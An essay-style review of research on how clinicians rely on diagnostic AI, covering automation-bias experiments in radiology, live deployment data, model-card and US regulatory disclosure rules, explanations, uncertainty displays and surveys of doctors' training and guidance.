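A clinician can even become surer of a diagnosis when the AI's prediction should make her doubt it. Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, and she sees a worrying shadow that makes her 80% sure this patient has it. The AI gives a probability of 40%, and she becomes surer because that is well above 10%. But if the AI normally gives 90% when a shadow like this one is due to disease, 40% should make her less sure. This kind of error could explain why the AI's uncertain predictions did the most harm.

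Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore solve only part of the problem. In the first case, giving the AI full weight would have moved the radiologist to 90% instead of 75%, even further from the correct 60%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. Their model describes the pattern of answers, but radiologists may not actually reason this way. The researchers also tested only one X-ray algorithm, from 2019, and judged the answers against expert opinion because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

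### Who makes which mistake

Many people assume that novices gain most from AI and are most easily misled by it. Some small studies support the first assumption. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a 2023 study, radiologists with little experience improved most with AI help, but the overall gain, from 181 to 188 correct out of 240, was not statistically significant.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, tested the assumption on 140 of the radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment. The AI improved some radiologists' accuracy and reduced others'. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI nor accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit.

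Their analysis also shows how earlier studies could have gone wrong. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists read 30 X-rays without AI, and one makes more mistakes by chance, so she looks less skilled. When she reads the same X-rays again with AI, she will probably make fewer mistakes even if the AI does nothing, so it will seem to have helped her. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Yu and colleagues avoided it by using one set of patients to measure each radiologist's skill and another to measure the benefit from AI. When they used the same patients for both, weaker radiologists misleadingly appeared to gain more.

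Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, similarly found that junior clinicians performed worse than senior ones when both used AI, but this difference appeared only after adjusting for the type of scan.

The second part of the assumption, that novices are more easily misled, has better support. The inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment did worst when the suggestion was wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the software's marks, but only 7 of 30 with them.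 Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

These results are consistent with those of Yu and colleagues, who measured the overall effect of AI across right and wrong predictions. A novice might lose more from wrong outputs but gain more from right ones, and end up with the same overall benefit as an expert. Experience may also make doctors slower to accept good advice, as it seemed to with the cardiologists.

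Gaube and colleagues found that doctors from outside radiology followed wrong advice more often than radiologists did, but within each group, neither years of experience nor any other characteristic they measured predicted who would follow it. Senior doctors may therefore need safeguards too, especially if they use AI outside their own specialty.

The task matters too, and results differ on which kind of AI error does more damage. In the Nottingham experiment, missed cancers were clearly the more damaging error. In the chest X-ray experiment, predictions that were too high did more harm than predictions that were too low by the same amount. This may be because radiologists' own estimates were often too high, so a low prediction moved them in the right direction. The Nottingham software marked areas of the image instead of giving a probability for each condition, and clinicians may have paid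 less attention to unmarked areas.

Most of this research is on radiology, but in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians judging written cases of respiratory failure also did worse with a deliberately biased AI. The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers wrong suggestions while they were scanning a patient. Sonographers choose which images to take while scanning, so a wrong suggestion could affect what they look for as well as how they interpret what they see.

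### What experiments leave out

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be in a hospital. It made up 25% of cases in the Gaube experiment, 30% of the main set in the Dratsch experiment and 28 of the 60 cases in the Nottingham study. Participants who notice several errors may become suspicious, so doctors who rarely see a tool fail could be easier to mislead than these results suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* says the Dratsch experiment gives the clearest estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures directly to practice.

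Other studies tested only correct advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), emergency doctors assessed chest X-rays for a collapsed lung using AI output that was always correct. The AI led them to order more chest scans, mostly for patients who did have the condition. The doctors responded to good advice, but they might have responded the same way to bad advice.

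The way researchers count mistakes can also exaggerate automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, counted a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, though some trainees might have made the same mistake on their own. Studies can make any AI look more useful by denying the comparison group outside help, which few doctors would accept in practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) did this, whereas doctors without GPT-4 in the Goh diagnosis trial could still look things up.

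Participants in an experiment also know that their mistakes won't harm a patient. They might therefore take less care than usual, or they might take more because they know someone is checking. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that this didn't matter much in their experiment. Their participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

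The lack of time pressure in that experiment is harder to dismiss. Participants had no explicit time limit and took an average of 2.8 minutes per patient. No phone calls about other patients interrupted them, and they weren't at the end of a night shift. Fatigue and interruptions would probably increase over-reliance on a tool that offers a quick answer. They could also increase under-reliance if doctors dismiss alerts to save time.

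### Evidence from live care

Studies of real patients avoid most of these problems but have others. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied software that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. A large US academic health system introduced the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. When the software flagged a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert.

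Radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Some difference is appropriate if most of the patients scanned don't have a clot. Such software has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%, according to a meta-analysis the researchers cite. If 100 of every 1,000 scans showed a clot, software with those figures would give 214 positive results, of which only 88 (41%) would be right, and 786 negative results, of which 774 (98%) would be right. An 84% agreement rate for positive results would then be far too high, but it might be about right if this hospital's software was more accurate or clots were more common.

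The radiologists also rejected fewer positive flags over time, from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second, after which the figure levelled off. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or stopped checking it so carefully. The researchers can't tell which, because they don't know the true diagnosis for every patient. If 20% of the flags were wrong throughout, for example, the radiologists must have rejected some correct flags in the first year and accepted some wrong ones in the second. Improvements to the software's interface could also have affected their behaviour.

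Some radiologists rejected half of all positive flags while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to reject a positive flag, and experience had no clear relationship with agreement. The software also recorded how often radiologists hovered the cursor over its alerts. Those who hovered over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags. Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely hovered (8% of alerts) and among those who often did (45%). The researchers suggest that those who rarely hovered were bypassing the software and those who often did were checking it closely. If so, two radiologists with the same agreement rate could be using the software in different ways.

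Follow-up scans only partly show who was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software didn't find, the radiologist and the software agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. The original diagnosis could have been wrong, or treatment could have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan, and they were probably not typical. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about individual decisions, and the researchers have not yet estimated the software's causal effect on patients.

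### How better models change the problem

Much of this evidence comes from older tools, even in new papers. The August 2026 version of the chest X-ray paper tests an algorithm from 2019, and the Goh trials used GPT-4. More accurate tools should reduce the total harm from over-reliance. If the inexperienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment had reacted the same way to a system that was wrong 5% of the time instead of 30%, they would have got about 77% of mammograms right instead of 62%.

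Yu and colleagues found a similar link between the AI's accuracy and its effect on radiologists. On a 100-point probability scale, AI predictions within 20 points of the reference answer reduced radiologists' average error by 0.7 points, while predictions more than 80 points off increased it by 17 points. Only 371 readings involved AI errors this large, compared with 176,130 that involved predictions within 20 points.

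As an AI tool's errors become rarer, however, a doctor's overrides are more likely to do harm. Suppose a doctor uses a tool to make yes-or-no decisions, and overrides half of its wrong outputs and 5% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases if those rates stay the same as the tool improves.

| Tool's accuracy | Wrong outputs she corrects | Right outputs she overrides | Final decisions correct |
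|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 860 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 905 |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 941 |

The clinician raises the number of correct decisions from 800 to 860 with the least accurate tool, but lowers it from 980 to 941 with the most accurate. Her patients are still better off than they were with the older tool, but they would do better still if she never overrode the more accurate one. To avoid reducing its accuracy, she could override no more than 10 of its 980 correct outputs, or about 1%. The August 2026 *JAMA* essay's argument against correcting a superior AI is based on this arithmetic.

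The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are. Most patients would probably want her to keep checking if the 10 errors she corrects are missed cancers and the 49 correct outputs she overrides lead only to an extra scan, but not if she is overriding correct warnings of cancer.

A doctor will also find it harder to learn when a more accurate tool fails. If she uses it for ten patients a week, she would see about two errors a week at 80% accuracy, but only one every five weeks at 98%, and she might not recognise that one as an error. The remaining errors may also be of a different kind. She could catch most of them if they occur in cases that a person would find easy and she is still checking for errors, but she is unlikely to catch half of them if the cases are difficult for everyone.

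A clinician's corrections are most likely to help when she has information the tool doesn't, such as the clinical history in the chest X-ray experiment or the tender wrist in the fracture case. A general feeling that the tool might be wrong is a much weaker reason to override it, and becomes weaker as the tool improves.

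## Explanations, confidence scores and product labels

Doctors can follow guidance to understand an AI tool's purpose and limits only if someone has given them usable information about both. A product label mainly helps them judge the tool as a whole. An explanation of a particular output, or a score showing how likely that output is to be right, could help with an individual patient, but in experiments explanations and scores have often failed to make doctors better at spotting wrong advice.

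### What a label contains

A model card is a short, standardised description of an AI model, covering what it is for, how its developers built and tested it, and where it shouldn't be used. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) in the United States designed a medical version, the Model Facts label. The first label was for Sepsis Watch, a tool that warns of sepsis, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) has a voluntary model card, which developers fill in to show buyers such as health systems a model's uses and limitations. The card also specifies which clinical staff should use the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*.

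In a letter to the federal government, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels. The comparison works for fixed facts, such as who developed a tool, but less well for accuracy. Unlike the sugar content of a cereal, the share of a tool's alerts that are right depends on the patients.

Suppose a sepsis tool has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a test where 10% of patients had sepsis, 47% of its alerts were right, and the label gives that figure. On a ward where 2% of patients have sepsis, about 14% of alerts would be right. A nurse could correct the label's figure only if the label also stated how common sepsis was in the test and she knew how common it is on her ward.

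### The US rules on source attributes

The United States made this kind of information compulsory for some tools, but is now removing the requirement. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs the certification programme for electronic health record software. Hospitals have to use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. From January 2025, under a rule called HTI-1, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about the tool.

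The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes these requirements as the closest the country had come to a model-card mandate. Developers also had to look for possible harms from their tools and reduce them. The table groups some of the attributes by how a clinician could use them.

| Information | How it could change a clinician's confidence |
|---|---|
| Developer and source of funding | She can consider whether someone benefits from a particular kind of output |
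| Intended use and uses out of scope | She can discount an output for a patient or decision the tool wasn't built for |
| Training and test data | She can compare those patients with her own |
| External validation and fairness tests | She can see whether accuracy held up elsewhere and in different groups |
| Maintenance schedule | She can tell whether the performance figures may be out of date |

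The rule required developers to describe this information in plain language, but they could show it on the screen, put it behind a further click or provide a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). A developer could therefore comply without showing any figures next to an alert.

In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider deregulation of health software. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep it, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. ONC kept 20 of the 34 certification criteria it had planned to remove, but still dropped this requirement. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and ends both the source-attribute and the risk-management requirements on 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT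 Certification*.

Developers can still publish model cards, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it is unclear whether that would bring new transparency requirements, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### Whether labels reach the bedside

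ONC's main reason was that the information wasn't reaching clinicians. Developers had told it that most clinical users did not engage with the source attributes. In its proposal, ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

Developers had an interest in making this argument because they bore the cost of the rule, but it is plausible. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert should go to the patient before opening a page of facts about the software. However, how often clinicians opened the cards is weak evidence of whether the contents were useful. A link to 31 attributes is unlikely to affect a decision that takes seconds. A line on the alert itself saying that about one in seven of these alerts is correct on this ward might affect it, but ONC's figures on use can't show whether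 it would.

A large majority of commenters opposed the proposed change, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some pointed out that the cards' real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. These teams do the vetting in the first stage of Health Education England's framework. They have time to compare a developer's test population with the hospital's patients, and could turn the result into a short instruction for staff.

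Hospitals and clinicians objected that dropping the standard disclosures would leave healthcare providers to vet AI for themselves. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power, and its clinicians may end up with a tool whose limits no one there knows.

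### The FDA's condition of independent review

The FDA approaches the same problem from the other direction. It leaves some software unregulated if clinicians can check its recommendations for themselves. Its latest guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced a version issued only three weeks earlier. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

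1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

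The first criterion keeps all image-reading tools under FDA oversight. The fourth determines how much information clinicians must be able to see in many risk scores and treatment recommenders. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm.

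The FDA now also says that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth criterion, because a clinician may have no chance to review anything. It still hasn't defined "time critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out. In one example from the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, as long as it meets the other conditions. The same software would remain under oversight if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

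The independent-review condition suits some recommendations better than others. If software suggests an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stay and previous antibiotics, a doctor can check all three and decide whether the suggestion follows. If a model combines 100 variables into a 12% risk, she can check that the inputs are correct but can't work out for herself why the answer is 12% instead of 30%. She can learn how the model performed on other people by reading how the developer validated it.

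The condition also concerns what the software is intended to do, and none of the four criteria requires a developer to test whether clinicians actually review the basis of a recommendation or catch more errors when they do. In effect, the doctor's ability to check the software replaces the FDA's own review. Yet ONC dropped its requirements partly on the ground that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. The FDA does not review tools that meet all four criteria as devices. Their developers still have a reason to describe them well, because poor information could bring the software back under FDA oversight.

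### What an explanation should tell a doctor

An explanation is about a single output. Image-reading software might colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced its output, or show similar images from earlier patients. A risk calculator might list the test results that raised a patient's score, and a language model can write reasons for its diagnosis.

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Suppose software reports pneumonia because a marker in the corner of the X-ray shows that staff took the image with a portable machine, which hospitals use for sicker patients. A faithful heat map would colour the marker, and the doctor should place little confidence in the result. An unfaithful map might colour a hazy patch in the lung, which would be more convincing but would hide the reason for doubt.

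Developers can test a map's faithfulness by covering the coloured area and running the software again. If the answer barely changes, the area probably mattered less than the map indicated. Doctors at work can't normally do this, so they tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes medical sense to them, which only tests whether it is persuasive.

Even a faithful heat map shows only where the software found its evidence. From a coloured patch at the base of the lung, a clinician can't tell whether the software read the area as fluid, infection or collapse, or whether it was right. If the map covers a shadow she has already noticed, the output probably relies on some of the same evidence she did, so she should raise her estimate only a little. She has reason to look again if the map covers an area she hadn't looked at closely.

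### What happened when doctors saw explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether image explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The study gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

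Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave attentive clinicians a clue that something was wrong.

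| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that could easily be due to chance. The heat maps contained the information clinicians needed, but most clinicians didn't use it to reject the advice. About two-thirds of them hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, which may be why an oddly placed patch of colour didn't worry them. Some may not have known how to read a heat map. The study is therefore a fair test of giving explanations to ordinary hospital clinicians, but weaker evidence of what people could do after learning how such models fail.

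The type of explanation can also matter. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), published in *Radiology*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues gave 220 doctors (132 radiologists and 88 from internal or emergency medicine) chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw local explanations, which marked the important area on the patient's image. Others saw global explanations, which used images from earlier cases to show what the AI based its diagnosis on.

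When the advice was right, doctors were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. Compared with global explanations, local ones helped doctors accept good advice but didn't help them reject bad advice. Doctors also spent less time considering advice that came with a local explanation, and were quicker to go along with it whether it was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues called this "simple trust".

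A hospital might still choose the local explanations. Doctors' accuracy was 7.5 points higher with them when the AI was right and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. On these figures, local explanations would lead to more correct diagnoses overall with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But overall accuracy is a poor basis for the choice if most of the AI's wrong outputs are missed cancers. With either kind of explanation, doctors who received wrong advice reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time.

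### Reasons written by a language model

The reasons a language model gives are easier to read than a heat map, but they may be a less accurate account of how it reached its answer. The model produces them the same way as the rest of its text, so they can make a good medical argument without describing what led to the answer. It can usually produce an equally fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis.

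Written reasons can still help. In a vignette experiment, radiologists who saw the reasoning behind a language model's diagnosis made better decisions, and the researchers concluded that it helped them find and correct the model's errors. The reasons can help even if they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. If a model recommends discharge because the heart tracing is normal, a doctor can look at the tracing and catch the mistake if it isn't. A statement that the patient's symptoms are "typical of muscular pain" is much less useful, because it sounds like expert judgement but gives her nothing to check.

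*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics (DBMI), describes a study in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to test their own thinking, while lay people and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt it as their own view. Physicians lost some of this advantage when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement to compare it with. Deference was particularly strong when a language model's explanation was shown first.

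### How tools display uncertainty

A score seems to avoid these problems by showing the doctor how likely an output is to be right. *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a December 2024 preprint by Gray, Page and colleagues, reviewed 130 tools that clinicians used or makers had released to the public. Of these, 90 expressed some uncertainty in the output. The most common method, used in 68 tools, was to give a probability, such as a 70% risk, with no indication of how precise it was.

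Two patients can have the same predicted risk even though one prediction is much less certain. Suppose a model gives both a 20% risk, and doctors normally treat at 10%. The model has learned from thousands of people like the first patient, and the plausible range is 18% to 22%. The second patient has an unusual combination of conditions, and the range is 5% to 45%. The case for treating the first patient is clear, but the doctor has good reason to order another test for the second. She can't tell which prediction is less certain if the screen shows only "20%" for both.

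Turning a probability into a category can hide even more. Of the tools reviewed, 51 sorted patients into risk levels. Gray and colleagues found that only 35 papers on such tools explained how the boundaries between levels were set, and in 17 of those papers the boundaries were arbitrary. One tool labelled a patient's risk "low" if the probability was below 50%, "medium" up to 75% and "high" above that. A patient with a 49% chance of the event would therefore be labelled "low risk", which most doctors would take to mean a much smaller chance.

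Some tools do better, such as QRISK3, which estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. It gives the risk as a percentage, restates it as the number of people affected in a crowd of 100, and draws that crowd as icons. This makes the size of the risk easier to grasp, but it doesn't show how certain the estimate is. The review covered only tools described in journals up to March 2024, many of them based on traditional statistics, so newer commercial products may display uncertainty differently.

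Even when displayed well, a precise-looking confidence score is misleading if the model is badly calibrated. Statements of confidence in a language model's output are also often a poor guide to its accuracy.

### A traffic light for language-model advice

One way round this is to have other models rate the advice. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such ratings after their 2025 trial found that wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with training in AI to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations.

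One group saw only the recommendations. The other also received a nudge, meaning a prompt that steers people's attention but leaves them free to choose. It had two parts:

- **A baseline cue** told doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions.
- **A case-specific signal** gave each recommendation an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. Three language models from different families rated the recommendation, and the signal used the average. Red meant that the rating was below ChatGPT's baseline, and orange that it was above.

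The baseline cue is meant to affect how often a doctor follows the AI, while the colour is meant to affect which recommendations she doubts. Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning against an expert rubric. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so it probably helped, but the benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

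The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked, because the same doctors received both the colour and the benchmark figure. The colour seems the more likely cause, because a benchmark figure is the same for every recommendation. The figure also poorly reflected the accuracy of the advice in this trial, since half the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The 7.6-point gain also doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more correct advice. The researchers' main hypothesis concerned the cases with planted errors, and doctors could do better on those by becoming more suspicious of all advice. Even if the gain is an average over all six cases, it could combine a 20-point gain on the three flawed cases with a 4.8-point loss on the three sound ones. Ruling this out requires separate results for right and wrong advice, as in the measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

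### When the signal is wrong

A traffic light is itself an AI output, so a doctor has to decide how far to trust it. Suppose it shows red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations if half are wrong, as in the trial, and if one in ten is wrong, which is closer to what a hospital might accept.

| | Half of advice wrong | One in ten wrong |
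|---|---|---|
| Red signals | 450 | 170 |
| Red signals on wrong advice | 400 (89%) | 80 (47%) |
| Wrong advice without a red signal | 100 | 20 |

Under the trial's conditions, a doctor who rejected every recommendation marked red would usually be right. In the hospital, she would reject 90 correct recommendations along with 80 wrong ones, so a red mark there is a better reason to check a recommendation than to reject it.

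The 20 wrong recommendations without a red light may be more dangerous than those with one. A doctor who has advice from one AI system and apparent reassurance from three others is likely to check the advice less carefully than she would with no signal. Under the trial's scheme, an orange light on flawed advice would have indicated that it was better than ChatGPT's usual standard.

Using models from different families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The models may have been trained on many of the same textbooks and websites, and if they all make the same mistake about a rare disease, the signal will be most reassuring when ChatGPT is wrong about it. Other models may also detect errors that researchers plant more easily than ChatGPT's own errors. A hospital would need to test the signal on cases like those its doctors see before adopting it, measuring how often the light is red for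 ChatGPT's own errors and how often it is red for correct answers.

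## Whether written guidance and training change how clinicians rely on AI

Doctors see a traffic-light rating beside an AI recommendation as they decide whether to follow it, whereas they may read a regulator's guidance or take a course months before they see a wrong output. The guidance or training helps only if it changes what they do then. Many researchers have asked clinicians whether they want guidance and training, but far fewer have measured whether either changes which outputs clinicians follow.

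### Whether clinicians know the guidance

Written guidance can only influence doctors who know it exists, but surveys of doctors have mostly asked about training, not about whether they have read their regulator's or employer's advice on AI. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in action* reports a 2024 survey that did ask about awareness, among field epidemiology fellows (public health professionals learning to investigate outbreaks) in Canada, the United States and Europe. Of those who answered, 47% knew of their institution's AI policy or guidelines, 42% were unsure whether one existed and 11% said there wasn't one. Of the 49 who knew of a policy, 33 knew where to find it, or about a third of everyone who answered. The fellows weren't treating patients, so these figures are only a rough indication of what a survey of hospital doctors might find.

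British GPs may have little written guidance on AI. In the Uppsala University survey, 95% reported no formal training in generative AI, and they had little guidance from employers. Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports a similar complaint, that guidance from local NHS bodies on which tools are appropriate and safe is "incredibly patchy". The Royal College of Physicians has called for NHS guidance on using AI tools safely, even though the General Medical Council already explains how doctors' standards apply to AI. The college's members may not know about the council's page, or may want something more specific.

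### What doctors say about their own judgement

The most detailed British figures come from *Exploring doctors’ perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, supported by the General Medical Council. The researchers contacted a random sample of about 30,000 doctors on the UK medical register, and 929 completed the survey between December 2023 and January 2024. Only 12% agreed that they had had enough training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI, while 70% disagreed. Just 44% said they understood the risks of AI in their own area of practice.

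Doctors who used AI answered questions about the system they used most. Those who mainly used decision-support systems gave very different answers from those who mainly used generative AI.

| Statement about the system | Decision-support users who agreed | Generative AI users who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| I have had sufficient training on it | 56% | 15% |
| I could explain its outputs to patients, if appropriate | 70% | 34% |
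| I know how to raise concerns about it | 44% | 20% |
| It improves my clinical decisions | 62% | 19% |

Much of this gap probably comes from how doctors get the tools. A hospital that buys stroke software can arrange training and name someone to receive complaints, but nobody is responsible for either when a doctor uses a chatbot on her own phone. Esnaashari and colleagues also found that doctors who had received training were more likely to say they knew how to raise concerns, although conscientious doctors may be more likely both to get training and to learn this.

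About 3% of the doctors contacted took part in the survey, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey is nearly three years old and predates the full rollout of Microsoft Copilot, so repeating it today could give quite different results.

The General Medical Council then commissioned interviews with 17 of the respondents who used AI, held between August and October 2024. According to its report, *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*, these doctors were much more assured. They were confident that they understood their professional responsibilities and could manage the risks, and they accepted responsibility for every decision AI had informed. Many felt able to override an AI system if necessary. They still wanted more education and clarification from regulators about the responsibilities and risks.

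AI use doesn't fully explain the difference between the survey and the interviews. Among AI users in the survey, only 53% said they understood the risks in their area, and 37% said they understood who was responsible if a decision involving AI was wrong. The interviewees may have been unusually confident. They may also have been answering an easier question, since a doctor can know that she is responsible for her own decisions without knowing what the hospital or the manufacturer is responsible for.

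Clinicians who feel able to override a system may still not notice when they should. The radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were free to reject the wrong mammogram categories, but most of them still got those mammograms wrong. The interviewees mentioned over-reliance as a concern for the future, although experiments had already found it in practising doctors. Because interviews record what people believe about their own judgement, they miss cases in which a doctor follows a wrong output without noticing.

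The interviews contain one observation about behaviour. According to the General Medical Council, some doctors spent longer checking the results of certain decision-support systems because they doubted the systems' accuracy. The extra checking took up time the tools were meant to save. Nobody compared the doctors' doubts with the tools' error rates, so it is unclear whether the checking went to the tools that needed it.

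### Endorsement

Clinicians in later studies, like Health Education England's interviewees, say that endorsement would make them more willing to adopt a product. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, a survey of 756 professionals, 60% said they would adopt AI if guidelines endorsed it, compared with 25% who wanted to see colleagues use it successfully. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which combines many interview studies, reports that clinicians expected professional organisations to set frameworks for AI and felt they needed these before they could trust individual products.

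A hospital's backing has a similar effect. One doctor in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* said the tool "seems more credible when the whole institution has put weight behind it", because he trusted the institution to have added safeguards. This is reasonable, since he can't test the software on thousands of X-rays himself, and an institution that has done so knows more about its general accuracy.

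Clinicians who trust their institution may not check an AI tool's output carefully. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* describes interviews with 20 professionals about a tool to help manage patients with several long-term conditions. Sixteen agreed that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision the AI advised. But one GP said he would probably trust the tool highly because "I assume it's gone through the right clinical governance", and that he wouldn't double-check it because that would defeat the purpose. If his colleagues think the same way, GPs are trusting the hospital to have prevented wrong outputs, even though it is relying on them to catch any that occur.

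An experiment on patients gives some idea of how much endorsement and regulatory approval can affect trust in AI. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* varied the facts people read about an AI device. Expert endorsement multiplied the odds that they would trust its results by 1.30, which would raise the share from 50% to about 57%. Regulatory approval multiplied the odds of having doubts by 0.61 and the odds of wanting a second opinion by 0.63. High performance, compared with low performance, multiplied the odds of having doubts by 0.77. Approval may therefore have reassured people more than good performance did, although the margins of error overlap.

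If clinicians react in the same way, approval would make them less inclined to check, however accurate the tool is. They may react differently, because they know more about how medical products are approved and because checking is part of their job. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 420 US family and internal medicine physicians. But the experiment varied how much information they received about a decision-support tool, not who had endorsed it, and measured their confidence and their perceptions of the tool.

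No published experiment appears to have compared clinicians who were given a guidance document, or an endorsement by a body such as NICE, with clinicians who weren't, to see how often each group follows correct and wrong AI outputs. Surveys can show whether doctors know about guidance, want it and expect it to reassure them, but not whether that reassurance leads them to trust correct outputs rather than wrong ones.

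A made-up example shows what a survey would miss. Suppose that when doctors using a fracture tool get the first answer wrong, they adopt the tool's correct advice 50% of the time, and when they get it right, they keep their answer against wrong advice 70% of the time. NICE then endorses the tool, and the first figure rises to 70% while the second falls to 50%. The doctors are more confident and use the tool more, so a survey would record a success. But the two figures still add up to 120%, so the doctors are more willing to follow advice and no better at telling good advice from bad.

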